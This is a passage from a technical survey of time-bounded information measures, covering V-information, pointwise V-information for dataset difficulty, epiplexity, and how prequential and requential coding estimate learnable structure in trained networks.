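R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family. To calculate it, we attach a random plus or minus sign to each example and measure how strongly the models' log-probabilities can correlate with those signs. A family that can fit noise has a high R_N. For many families, R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

B limits the size of the log-probabilities, and δ sets the chance that the bound fails. If B is 5 nats (natural-logarithm units), no model can give any outcome a probability below about 0.7%. With 10,000 examples and 98% confidence, the second term is then about 0.3 nats. A million examples reduce it to 0.03. The logistic regressions in the XOR example break this assumption unless we limit their weights, because the loss from a confident wrong prediction otherwise has no upper limit.

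Mutual information is much harder to estimate for complicated data. Xu and colleagues analysed two popular neural estimators, CPC and NWJ. CPC's estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of its batch size, which is 7 bits for batches of 128, however much information there is. NWJ's estimate has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/N when it works optimally, where I is the true value in nats and N is the number of samples. If the true value is 20 bits, an estimate from 10,000 samples has a standard deviation of at least about 15 bits.

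In their first experiment, Xu and colleagues tested whether V-information could recover how a set of variables depend on each other. The Chow–Liu algorithm does this by finding the tree of links with the most total mutual information. Xu and colleagues replaced mutual information with V-information, which also gave each link a direction. They simulated six systems with 7 or 20 variables, each made up of ten numbers, and repeated every simulation ten times with between 10 and 5,000 samples. Their trees had fewer wrong links than trees built with CPC, NWJ or a third neural estimator. In a system where 19 variables all depended on the twentieth, they recovered the correct tree from about 100 samples using a family of Gaussian models.

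The paper also tests V-information on estimation problems with a natural direction. On simulated data for 20 genes with 660 measurements, V-information from cubic polynomials identified which genes regulate which more accurately than four standard estimators of mutual information. On videos of two moving digits, V-information from a family of image models put all 20 frames in the right order. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so the original Chow–Liu algorithm could not use it to order them. V-information still recovered the order of frames that were fewer than nine steps apart.

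A poorly chosen V can miss information that other predictors can use, as an experiment on fairness shows. Some developers try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age, from the features that a decision system receives. They train the features so that an adversary network can't predict the attribute, which amounts to minimizing V-information for the adversary's family. Xu and colleagues did this for three families on three datasets covering income, credit and health, then tried to recover the attribute with each family. The features usually hid the attribute best from the family they were trained against. In one case, features that resisted a predictor based on weighted averages of nearby examples still let a small neural network recover the attribute with an AUC of 0.857. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other,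 so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Scoring individual examples

V-information is an average over a whole dataset. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, broke it down into a score for each example, called pointwise V-information or PVI:

PVI(x→y) = log g′[x](y) − log g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the best model in V that receives the input, and g is the best one that doesn't. To estimate them, we fine-tune one copy of a network on the data and another on the same labels with blank inputs. If there are three equally common labels, g gives each a probability of 1/3. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is log₂(0.9 × 3), or about 1.4 bits. If g′ gives it only 0.05, the PVI is about −2.7 bits, which means g′ predicts the label worse than g does without the input. The average PVI over held-out examples estimates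 V-information.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used PVI to study SNLI, a dataset in which the task is to predict whether a given premise implies a given hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the average PVI in bits for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

| Correct answer | Full text | Words in random order | Hypothesis only | Premise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implies | 1.188 | 1.130 | 0.573 | 0.032 |
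| Contradicts | 1.309 | 1.224 | 0.585 | −0.016 |
| Neither | 1.064 | 0.984 | 0.553 | −0.016 |

Shuffling the words in SNLI hardly changes the usable information, and the hypothesis alone gives about half of it, although the task is to judge how two sentences relate. A model can therefore do well on much of SNLI without the reasoning the dataset was meant to test. Ethayarajh and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a dataset of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The full text gave BERT 0.724 bits of usable information, and 50 offensive words alone gave it 0.490.

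Very low PVI scores can reveal labelling errors. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, "Cynthia chewed." has a PVI of −3.5 bits and the label "ungrammatical", which Ethayarajh and colleagues judged to be wrong. Across SNLI, CoLA and a third dataset, BERT began to make errors when PVI fell below about 0.5 bits. SNLI examples that were hard for one model were largely hard for others, with correlations above 0.8. On CoLA the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65, so PVI depends on the model as well as the example.

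Later work has turned these scores into routine tools for filtering and testing datasets. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses PVI to choose which training examples to drop. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) used V-information to build ten tests for datasets, including one for whether a single feature contains all the information a model can use. They found that in data recording which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the difference in length often predicts the choice.

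Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied the measure to more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, to find out whether sellers' texts had changed in ways that influence AI shopping agents. They had GPT-5-mini select or pass on each listing, and balanced the sample so that the decision had 1 bit of entropy. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, to predict the decision with and without the text. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 held 0.645 bits about the decision. Later listings held 0.143 bits more, out of a possible 0.355.

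A higher figure means that the agent's decision is easier to predict from the text, not that the agent selects more products. In a study with human respondents, Frey and Ethayarajh found almost no change in the information usable by people (−0.015 bits, 95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014). For drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, the information usable by the machine didn't rise either. The data are observational, so they can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change.

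It is also unclear how much of the rise came from making existing information easier to use. When Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini reword old listings while keeping the facts, usable information rose by only 0.019 bits. Later sellers may have included different facts, which could raise mutual information as well.

### The cost of finding the model

V-information depends on both the data and the family of models V, so a figure in bits means little until we know V. Even then, it describes the best model in V, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example in which two systems receive the same informative input and share the same V. One predicts perfectly and the other is wrong half the time, but the V-information is 1 bit for both.

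Estimates of usable information depend on the models that training happens to produce, and Frey and Ethayarajh note that training a large language model isn't guaranteed to find the best one in its family. The estimate will be too low if the model trained with the input falls short of the best, and too high if the model trained without the input does.

The more serious difficulty for an observer with limited computing power is that V limits the computation a model may use when it runs, but not the computation needed to find the model. For example, Fortnow's model with an AES key stored in its weights runs quickly, but no efficient training process can find it. If V contains all fast programs, it includes this model, so the ciphertext has as much V-information about the topic as the plaintext, and decryption doesn't increase it. The same problem affects the RSA example when the key is fixed,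 because some fast program has the private key built in. The RSA example works for Xu and colleagues because they chose a V that contains language models but no decryption programs. A one-way permutation has no key to store, so the parity example still works even if V contains all polynomial-time predictors.

The PAC bound counts examples, not computing time, so it doesn't help here. A family could contain one decryption program for each of the 2^128 possible AES keys, plus the constant predictors that optional ignorance requires. Rademacher complexity grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models, so with B = 5 and ten million examples the whole error bound is about 0.1 nats. The data would be enough to identify the right program, but the search for it would still be infeasible.

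Finzi and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that the best model in V may be one that only unlimited data or computing power could produce. Their own measure puts training and use under a single time limit.

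## How is learnable structure separated from apparent randomness?

A student could study a book of random digits and learn nothing from it, even though nine digits in ten would be a surprise. Pseudoentropy and V-information measure this surprise, or how far an input reduces it, but not how much an observer has to learn to predict the data well. Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of that in January 2026 and called it epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

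They began with three statements that classical information theory supports but that seem wrong in practice:

1. Deterministic computation cannot create information. AlphaZero's training looks like a counterexample.
2. The amount of information in data does not depend on the order in which an observer receives it. For Shannon entropy, H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y). But it is easy to predict the product of two primes from the primes, and hard to predict the primes from the product. Language models also predict English text better from left to right than from right to left.
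3. A model trained to predict data can at best match the process that generated the data. If that process is simple, there should be little to learn. Yet simple rules can produce patterns that only a complicated model can predict in reasonable time.

Finzi and colleagues argue that all three conflicts disappear once the observer has a time limit and the measure separates structure from randomness.

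### The definition

A T-time probabilistic model is a program P that can do two things with n-bit strings, each within T(n) steps. Given a string x, it outputs a probability P(x), and these probabilities add up to 1 over all n-bit strings. Given random bits, it outputs a sample, and each x comes up with probability exactly P(x).

Let X be a random variable whose values are n-bit strings. In machine learning, X usually stands for a whole dataset and not a single example. Among all T-time models, P* is the one that minimizes

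|P| + E[ log 1/P(X) ]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode X using P's probabilities. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest. Epiplexity, S_T, and time-bounded entropy, H_T, are the two parts of this minimum:

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[ log 1/P*(X) ]

This is a two-part code with a time limit on the model and an average over possible data. The sum of the two parts is the time-bounded minimum description length, MDL_T(X). It is at least the Shannon entropy of X. It is also at most n plus a constant, because a short program can always model the data as fair coin flips.

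A pattern belongs in P* only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. For example, a pattern that takes 1,000 bits to state and saves a hundredth of a bit per example is worth including once the dataset has more than 100,000 examples. This is one reason epiplexity typically grows with the size of the dataset.

The time limit applies to everything P does. P can store the weights of a trained network, which takes bits, or contain the training procedure and rerun it, which takes time. Giving the observer more time never increases the total, but it can move bits between the two parts in either direction.

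S_T also has a conditional version, S_T(Y|X), in which the model receives X and predicts only Y. This suits tasks such as labelling images, which don't require a model of the images themselves. The condition can also be a fixed string, such as an existing model m. S_T(X|m) is then the structure in X that an observer who already has m would still need to add. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) uses these definitions unchanged, while *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) gives the observer separate budgets for parameters and inference computation.

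### Noise, a simple pattern and a generator

Let X be a million fair coin flips. A program of some fixed length c, perhaps a few dozen bits, can assign the same probability to every possible sequence of flips. Encoding X then takes a million bits. No model can do better on average, so a longer program would only add to the total description length. Epiplexity is therefore at most c, and time-bounded entropy is a million bits.

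Now let X be 010101… half the time and 101010… the other half, again a million bits long. A short program can check whether a string alternates and give each of the two possible strings a probability of 1/2. Epiplexity is again a few dozen bits, but time-bounded entropy is only one bit, because encoding X only requires specifying which of the two strings it is. This assumes the observer has enough time to read the whole string.

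A pseudorandom generator G can stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million-bit output X. A fast program can produce any possible output from the code for G and the right seed. The Kolmogorov complexity of each output is therefore at most 256 bits plus the length of G, even if we require programs to be fast. But the time-bounded entropy of X is almost a million bits.

These two figures are compatible because Kolmogorov complexity allows a different program for each string, which can include the seed, while time-bounded entropy requires one model for all the strings, chosen before the seed is drawn. That model could easily produce samples by running G on random seeds, but calculating a string's probability is hard. If different seeds give different outputs, the correct probability is 2^−256 for a string G can produce and zero for any other, and no efficient program can determine which strings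 G can produce.

Storing seeds in the model doesn't help. Suppose a model stores one seed, gives half of its probability to that seed's output and spreads the other half evenly over all strings. This makes the program 256 bits longer. The data's code becomes almost a million bits shorter if that seed comes up, which has a probability of 2^−256, and one bit longer otherwise.

For an observer with time to try every seed, the same data would have less randomness (time-bounded entropy would fall from about a million bits to 256) and more structure (epiplexity would rise by roughly the length of the code for G).

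None of these examples offers much to learn. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, Kotha suggests a better candidate, the set of theorems accepted by the proof-checking program Lean. With unlimited time, a short program can list them all. An observer with less time would probably do better with a longer program that stores frequently used pieces of mathematics. This is an intuition, not a proof, but it illustrates the kind of data that should have high epiplexity.

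### What a generator adds

Theorem 9 in Finzi and colleagues' paper makes the generator example precise. Let G stretch k random bits, U_k, into n bits, and suppose no efficient test can tell its output from coin flips with an advantage above ε. Then for any polynomial time limit,

n − 2 − nε < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c

S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε

If n is a million and ε is 2^−100, the term nε is far below one bit.

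The proof turns any model that saves bits into a test. For a model P and a whole number t, the test accepts a string if P encodes it in at most n − t bits. Because P's probabilities add up to 1, at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, so a string of n coin flips passes with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's output can pass only slightly more often, with probability at most 2^−t + ε. Adding these probabilities for every t from 1 to n, and allowing one bit for rounding, gives an average saving of at most 2 + nε bits. Time-bounded entropy is therefore almost n. Since epiplexity and time-bounded entropy add up to at most n + c, epiplexity must be small.

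Theorem 12 compares the generator's output with its seed:

H_Poly(G(U_k)) − H_Poly(U_k) > n − k − nε − c

For the million-bit generator, the increase is about 999,744 bits, less a constant. HILL pseudoentropy increases in the same way. But epiplexity stays close to constant, so by this measure the generator has added only randomness. This agrees with Fortnow's result that no efficient model can do better on such data than by treating it as uniform.

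### When the order of prediction matters

Theorem 13 concerns a one-way permutation f. Let X be n fair coin flips and let Y = f(X). For every constant a, once n is large enough,

H_Poly(Y) + H_Poly(X|Y) > H_Poly(X) + H_Poly(Y|X) + a·log n

In Shannon's theory, predicting X and Y takes exactly n bits in either order. With a time limit, predicting X first and then Y still takes about n bits, because X is uniform and a short program computes Y = f(X). Predicting Y first also takes about n bits, since a permutation of uniform strings is uniform, but predicting X from Y then takes additional bits.

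If an efficient model gave the correct X a high probability on average, we could use it to invert f. The definition requires models to produce samples, and a sample from this model would often be the X that f maps to Y. But inverting f is infeasible, so no such model can exist. If no efficient program can invert f with probability above 2^−100, predicting X from Y takes at least 100 bits. For strings of 1,000 bits, predicting X and then Y therefore takes about 1,000 bits, while predicting Y and then X takes at least about 1,100.

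An efficient model that predicts well in the forward direction therefore cannot satisfy Bayes' rule. The rule requires the probability of X times the probability of Y given X to equal the probability of Y times the probability of X given Y. For at least one pair of X and Y, the model's two products must differ by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

The theorem is about time-bounded entropy, and Finzi and colleagues support the corresponding claim about epiplexity with experiments. All these proofs rely on the gap between polynomial time and anything slower, but two real observers may differ much less in computing power. Finzi and colleagues expect smaller gaps to matter for machine learning too, and point out that cryptographers have designed schemes around gaps as small as quadratic time, but haven't proved versions of their theorems for those cases.

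### Computations that are easy to undo

Some transformations cannot add much information even for an observer with a time limit. Let g be a reversible transformation whose inverse, g⁻¹, has a short program. Finzi and colleagues give the bound

MDL_T′(g(X)) ≤ MDL_T(X) + |g⁻¹| + c

where T′ is T plus the time needed to run g⁻¹. To find the probability of a transformed string, the observer undoes the transformation and uses the old model of X. For example, shifting every letter of a text by three places adds at most a few dozen bits, because the observer can shift the letters back.

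A model must also be able to produce samples, here by drawing a string from the old model and applying g to it. So, strictly, g must also be fast, and its code may add to the total. This matters little in practice, since whoever made the data has already run g.

The bound implies that a short, fast program can add a lot of information only if its transformation is hard to undo. Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding transformations with simple, efficient inverses when creating synthetic data. But a transformation that is hard to undo, such as a pseudorandom generator, may not produce anything worth learning. The bound also applies only to the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, so it doesn't determine how an increase would be divided between them.

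### Why a time limit on sophistication fails

Sophistication is an older measure similar to epiplexity, but without a time limit. Aaronson's *The First Law of Complexodynamics* describes the sophistication of a string as the length of the shortest program for a set in which that string is a typical member. It is low for a simple string, which can be the only member of its set, and for a random string, which is typical of the set of all strings. *Meaningful Information* shows that almost all the information in some strings is structure. However, Finzi and colleagues note that no formal system can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above some constant, typically a few thousand bits. Simply adding a time limit makes the measure trivial. Another definition of sophistication splits the shortest description of a string into a program and its input, and counts only the program.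 The program must halt on every input, which rules out a general-purpose interpreter that runs any code it receives, because some code never halts. With a time limit, the interpreter can use a timer to ensure that it always halts. The input can then be the shortest fast program for the string, so the same small interpreter counts as the structure of every string.

Epiplexity avoids this problem because its models must calculate probabilities as well as produce samples. An interpreter with a time limit could produce samples by running random programs, but to calculate the probability of a string, it would have to add up the probabilities of all the programs that print it, which would generally take far too long.

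Aaronson had proposed a different solution, in a post about why a cup of coffee looks most complicated while the milk is still mixing in. Without time limits, the sophistication and Kolmogorov complexity of a deterministic system after t steps are both at most about log t. Aaronson suggested measuring the length of the shortest fast program that samples from a set containing the string, provided that no fast program can use such samples to compress the string much further. Aaronson conjectured that this quantity rises and then falls as the milk mixes in, but had no proof.

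### Proving that structure exists

Proving that any data has high epiplexity is surprisingly hard. It isn't enough for X to always equal a fixed million-bit string w with no short description. A model that stores w is about a million bits long and leaves nothing to encode, while the uniform model is only c bits long and encodes w in a million bits, so the two totals are about the same. Repeating w many times doesn't help either, because a short program can treat the first copy as random and predict that the rest will match it.

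Theorem 10 uses cryptography to find data that a short program cannot handle in this way. If one-way functions exist, there are random variables X_n on n-bit strings with

S_Poly(X_n) = Ω(log n)

which means that epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n.

The construction starts from a pseudorandom function F_K. Anyone with the key K can compute it quickly, but without the key no efficient program can distinguish it from a function with random outputs. X consists of a random string x followed by F_K(x), with the same key every time. Suppose x and K each have 200,000 bits and F_K(x) has about 800,000. A model without the key needs about a million bits to encode X. Storing the key makes the model 200,000 bits longer, but then only the 200,000 bits of x have to be encoded, so the total is about 400,000 bits plus a constant.

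The proof then shows that very short programs can't match this total. A program that did so for a given key could also be used to distinguish F_K from a random function, so it can work for only a tiny share of keys. If K has m bits, there are fewer than 2m programs of up to log m bits. These are too few to cover all the keys, so P* must be longer than log m bits for at least one key.

In this example, log m is only about 18 bits, less than the fixed overhead of almost any useful program. The true epiplexity could be anywhere from 18 bits to about 200,000 bits, the length of the key.

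The bound is this weak partly because the proof assumes little about the function's security, only that an efficient test's advantage is negligible. Cryptographers often make stronger assumptions, for example that the advantage is at most 2^−√m. Under that assumption, the same counting argument rules out all programs shorter than about √m bits, or about 440 bits here. This bound grows as a power of n rather than as a logarithm, but it is still far less than the length of the key.

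Trained models appear to hold much more structure than either bound guarantees. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) compressed language models whose size and amount of training data were well balanced for their computing budget. The compressed models took up close to one bit per parameter, or about a billion bits for a billion-parameter model. By comparison, log n is only about 40 for a dataset of a trillion bits. The billion bits are an upper limit on the length of the model's description, and a much shorter program might predict the same text equally well. Finzi and colleagues call the structure that logarithmic growth allows "very modest", and far from the power-law growth they see in some natural data.

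The proof of Theorem 10 has another weakness as evidence about learning. It relies on a secret key as the structure, and for almost all keys no efficient learner could find a comparably good model from the data, however many examples it had. The key still counts toward epiplexity because the definition limits how long P* may run but not how long it takes to find P*. In Fortnow's example with a fixed AES key, storing the key adds 128 bits to the model and saves more than that once there are a few examples, so P* contains that key too.

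The definition is therefore open to Finzi and colleagues' objection to V-information. Unlike V-information, it counts the length of the model, but a key is short, so this adds little. *The program is still there* (2026) proves how wide the gap between existing and findable structure can be for individual strings. If one-way functions exist, there are N-bit strings that all have a fast program of about √N bits, yet no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. For example, a million-bit string could have a fast program of about 1,000 bits when even one of 500,000 bits is too hard to find. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) likewise describes epiplexity as a "static, in-principle quantity" that does not depend on how learning actually happens.

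To estimate epiplexity in practice, Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that train a neural network and then use it, so training time counts towards the time limit.

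## How is learnable structure estimated from a trained network?

Epiplexity is the length of a program. Writing out a trained network's weights is the obvious way to turn it into a program, but the result is usually far too long. A billion weights at 16 bits each take 16 billion bits, whether the network has trained on a trillion tokens (the words, characters or pixels it processes) or on ten. After ten tokens, the weights are still almost the same as the random numbers that training started from, which a pseudorandom generator can reproduce from a short seed.

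Standard methods of shrinking networks don't measure how much structure a network has learned. Rounding every weight to 4 bits gives 4 billion bits for any billion-parameter model, however much it has learned. Qiu and colleagues point out that a large network trained on a handful of examples must be highly compressible, yet its weights typically show none of the patterns that such methods exploit.

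Describing how the weights were produced takes fewer bits than describing them directly. The architecture, the training algorithm and the random seed have short descriptions, and once they are fixed, the weights depend only on the training data. It remains to decide how many bits to count for the data.

### Prequential coding

Prequential coding, which goes back to work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984, sends a dataset and a trained network together. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and repeat three steps:

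1. The sender encodes the next batch of data with the current network's probabilities, which takes log 1/P(batch) bits.
2. The receiver, who has the same network, decodes the batch.
3. Both train their networks on the batch in exactly the same way, so the networks stay identical.

The total cost is the sum of the losses, each measured just before the network trains on that batch. Most of this pays for the data and not for the network. To separate the two, Finzi and colleagues subtract the cost of encoding the same data with the finished network:

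|P| ≈ Σ [ log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i) ]

Here Z_i is a batch, P_i is the network just before training on it, and P_M is the finished network. On a graph, the estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss.

Suppose five batches take 8, 5, 4, 3.5 and 3 bits, a total of 23.5. If the finished network needs 3 bits for each batch, the data alone would take 15 bits, which leaves 8.5 for the network. These 8.5 bits are the sum of each batch's excess over 3 bits, 5 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.

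With random data, the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. With a simple repeating pattern, the loss drops almost at once, so the estimate is small. The estimate is large only if the loss falls by a large amount and keeps falling for a long time.

The calculation needs little more than the loss curve of an ordinary training run, provided the network sees each example only once. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses a version for models that must be retrained from scratch whenever new data arrive. This version retrains the model only at the ends of exponentially growing blocks of data, because the loss changes fastest at the start.

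The estimate has two gaps in rigour, the first of which is in the subtraction. Both 23.5 and 15 are upper bounds on the lengths of the shortest possible descriptions, and the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the true difference. If the shortest description of the data and network together were 20 bits, and that of the data given the network were 9, the network would account for 11 bits, not the estimated 8.5.

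The other gap concerns time. The subtraction relies on the symmetry of information, which states that, up to small terms,

K(P) = K(Z, P) − K(Z|P)

This guarantees that a program of about the right length exists, but it may be slow. Under a time limit the symmetry can fail, as it does for one-way permutations. So even if both terms are known exactly, there might be no program of the estimated length that rebuilds the network within the limit.

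### Requential coding

Networks trained on different random samples of web pages perform about equally well, so the code doesn't need to record the exact pages. Requential coding, which the same group developed, describes a training run on data that take far fewer bits to specify.

The method uses two networks. The teacher can be any sequence of models, but is usually an ordinary network in the course of training on real data. The student trains only on samples from the teacher. Each round has three steps:

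1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, using a pseudorandom generator whose seed the sender and receiver share.
2. The sender, who also has the teacher, chooses a candidate and transmits its number. The rule for choosing makes the selected batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The receiver regenerates the candidate with that number, and both sides train the student on it.

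If teacher and student agree completely, the first candidate will do, and its number costs almost nothing. If the teacher gives its own samples about 1,000 times the probability that the student gives them, the sender has to look through something like 1,000 candidates, and a number of that size takes about 10 bits. In general the cost per round is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher Q to student P, so

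|P| ≈ Σ KL(Q_i‖P_i)

The exact bound includes a small overhead, which in Qiu and colleagues' version is at most 32 bits for a batch with a divergence of 10,000 bits.

The receiver needs only the untrained student, the training procedure, the seed and the list of numbers. Together these form a complete program for reconstructing the trained student, and the program takes about as long to run as ordinary training. Its length is known without any subtraction or appeal to symmetry, so both gaps disappear. However, the code describes the student rather than the teacher, and the teacher may predict slightly better.

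In practice, researchers sample batches directly from the teacher, train the student on them and add up the divergences. They skip the sender's search because a divergence of 10,000 bits would require around 2^10,000 candidates. The total is enough to establish that a code of that length exists, and epiplexity doesn't count the time needed to find it.

Qiu and colleagues calculate that the measurement takes 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training, or 1.33 times if the teacher has already been trained. Finzi and colleagues report that it is typically 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential method, because the teacher has to keep generating samples. The slowdown is greatest with small batches and long sequences.

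An explicit code, unlike a rough estimate, can also be used to guarantee a limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The limit comes from a theorem in learning theory that requires a valid code, and it tightens as the code gets shorter relative to the number of training examples. With requential codes, Qiu and colleagues obtained tighter guarantees for language models of up to a billion parameters than 4-bit rounding would give, even if rounding did not make the models worse. For a model of 247 million parameters that reads web text one character at a time, the gap was guaranteed to be at most 0.26 nats per character.

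### Agreement between the two estimates

Finzi and colleagues applied both methods to four groups of data: cellular automata, two kinds of artificial inference problem, and natural datasets of text, chess and images. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the other. The two estimates correlated well, particularly within each group, but this isn't guaranteed on other data.

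The prequential estimate is larger because it in effect counts the student's whole remaining distance from the final loss at every step, whereas a teacher that stays close to the student takes fewer bits to follow. Suppose the teacher never changes and already matches the real data. The divergence at each step is then the student's loss minus the final loss, and the sum is exactly the prequential estimate, 8.5 bits in the example. If the teacher instead stays just one step ahead of the student, and we treat the gap between their losses as the divergence, the steps add 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, a total of 5.

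Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend requential coding when accuracy matters and the prequential estimate for rough rankings, especially when an expensive training run has already produced a loss curve.

### A formula from scaling laws

For datasets too large to experiment on, the loss curve can come from a scaling law. This is an empirical formula for the loss of a network with N parameters after training on D tokens:

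L(N, D) = E + (N0/N)^α + (D0/D)^β

E is the loss that no amount of data or parameters removes, and the other constants depend on the kind of data. During a single training run only the last term changes, so the first two cancel when we subtract the final loss. With β between 0 and 1, the area is

S ≈ ∫₀ᴰ [ (D0/u)^β − (D0/D)^β ] du

= D0^β · D^(1−β) / (1−β) − D0^β · D^(1−β)

= β/(1−β) · D0^β · D^(1−β)

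The remaining choice is how long to train. Suppose the dataset to be encoded has M tokens. Training until the loss falls by a further small amount e lowers the line marking the final loss along its whole length, which adds D·e to the area. It also saves M·e in encoding the dataset. More training is therefore worthwhile as long as D is less than M. With ample computing power, the best choice is D = M, so D in the formula becomes the size of the dataset.

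The formula implies that doubling the dataset multiplies epiplexity by 2^(1−β), which is an increase of 64% for language (β of about 0.285) and 35% for very small images (β of 0.566). When β is low, the loss falls slowly and the network is still learning new patterns late in training, so the estimate of structure is higher for datasets much larger than D0. A larger D0 also raises the estimate, because the loss then has further to fall.

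### Estimates for text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with online chess games and CIFAR-5M, a set of small images. They trained transformers of up to 160 million parameters, with a time limit of 6 × 10^18 floating-point operations, or FLOPs. The models read the text and the chess games one character at a time and the images one greyscale pixel at a time.

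The text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then the images. The images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact shade of each pixel. Structure made up a tiny fraction of the total in all three datasets.

The paper gives the size of these datasets as 1 billion tokens in a figure caption but 5 billion in the main text, and the appendix uses 5 billion for the test sets. The time limit supports 5 billion. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token and evaluation about 2, so training a 160-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens and then encoding another 5 billion takes about 6.4 × 10^18 FLOPs.

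Qiu and colleagues later used 5 billion tokens of each kind of data and obtained a ranking consistent with the earlier paper's. Random and repeating strings ranked lowest, images ranked higher, and text ranked highest. Several researchers worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

For a larger comparison, Finzi and colleagues applied the prequential formula to published scaling laws. They assumed a trillion tokens of each kind of data and a budget of 10^25 FLOPs, roughly what it took to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. The table lists their constants and the epiplexity calculated from their equations, converted to bits. "Codes" means that a separate program first replaced patches of the image or video with entries from a fixed list.

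| Data | β | D0 (millions of tokens) | Epiplexity (billions of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.285 | 1,490 | 79 |
| Images, 16×16 codes | 0.441 | 44 | 13 |
| Images, 32×32 codes | 0.560 | 163 | 12 |
| Video, 16×16×16 codes | 0.718 | 179 | 7 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.399 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.820 | 89 | 2.9 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.566 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The estimated learnable structure in language is about 10 gigabytes, or 3% of the total information in the text. With unlimited computing power and networks of this kind, it would be about 11 gigabytes (90 billion bits).

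These numbers are much less certain than the results of the small experiments. For every row, the equations give a network with more than a trillion parameters, so the estimates depend on the scaling laws holding at that size. The language constants come from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. The others come from 2020 work that counted parameters differently, which Finzi and colleagues had to correct for. The comparison also depends on what counts as a token. A trillion word fragments and a trillion pixels aren't equal amounts of data in any ordinary sense, and using codes instead of pixels as image tokens raises the estimate for images about three- or fourfold.

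### Dependence on architecture, optimiser and tuning

All these estimates depend on the learner as well as the dataset. Suppose a badly tuned network in the earlier example had losses of 8, 7, 6, 4 and 3 bits. It would end at the same loss on the same data, but the area would be 13 bits instead of 8.5. The prequential method can therefore count inefficient training as structure in the data.

The remedy is to try many settings and keep whichever gives the shortest total code in the time allowed. Here that is the better-tuned run, with 23.5 bits against 28. But the search is never complete. Finzi and colleagues considered only transformers trained with the Adam optimiser, and varied their size, shape and amount of training. Because the number of runs was limited, the curve of best results against computing time was jagged, so they smoothed it and kept one point from each run.

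The resulting estimate of epiplexity can be too high or too low. The total code length is an upper bound on the true minimum when the model's code is explicit, but the model part alone isn't a bound on epiplexity. A better program might contain less structure, or it might contain more and shorten the data's code by an even larger amount. Finzi and colleagues believe that such errors are too small to reorder datasets whose estimates are far apart. This is plausible for text and images, where the extrapolated gap is at least sixfold, but it gives little support to rankings based on small differences.

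Requential codes also depend on the teacher. Finzi and colleagues shortened theirs by averaging the teacher's recent weights and by pausing the teacher whenever it got too far ahead of the student. Qiu and colleagues also periodically reset the teacher to a copy of the student, then retrained it on real data until it recovered its former loss. This shortened the code without hurting performance, using the same data. They expect better teachers to shorten it substantially further.

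The estimate also depends on model size. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks also reduced the number of bits needed. An estimate from small models may therefore overstate how much structure is needed to predict the data that well.

The method also cannot subtract what a network forgets. Every round adds to the code, so a pattern learned early and later lost still counts. Memorised noise also counts. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing, but their guarantee on new data was best after about one pass. They therefore used only one pass when comparing datasets.

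### Cheaper scores

Both methods require a full training run, which makes them too slow to guide a network while it trains. *Compositional Objectives* describes a faster substitute that Zhang and Levin proposed in 2026. A fixed network with random weights turns each input into a list of features, and a linear formula then predicts the outputs from those features. The best linear formula has an exact solution, so no gradual training is necessary. If W is its matrix of weights, the score is

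S = ½ Σ log(1 + η·s_j²)

The numbers s_j are the singular values of W, which measure how strongly it acts in each independent direction, and η sets the level of detail. If ten directions each have η·s_j² = 3, the score is 10 bits. If the same total is concentrated in one direction, so that η·s_j² = 30, the score is only about 2.5 bits. The score is therefore higher when structure is spread over many directions.

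The score doesn't identify what the learnable structure is. *Compositional Objectives* proves that two representations of the same inputs can have identical scores even when a linear classifier can sort the inputs perfectly using one and only at chance level using the other. The score also depends heavily on the random network's input. The paper used the score to train image encoders on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then tested how accurately a linear classifier could name the objects from the encoders' output. Accuracy was 3.2% when the random network received whole images and 7.0% when it received partly masked ones.

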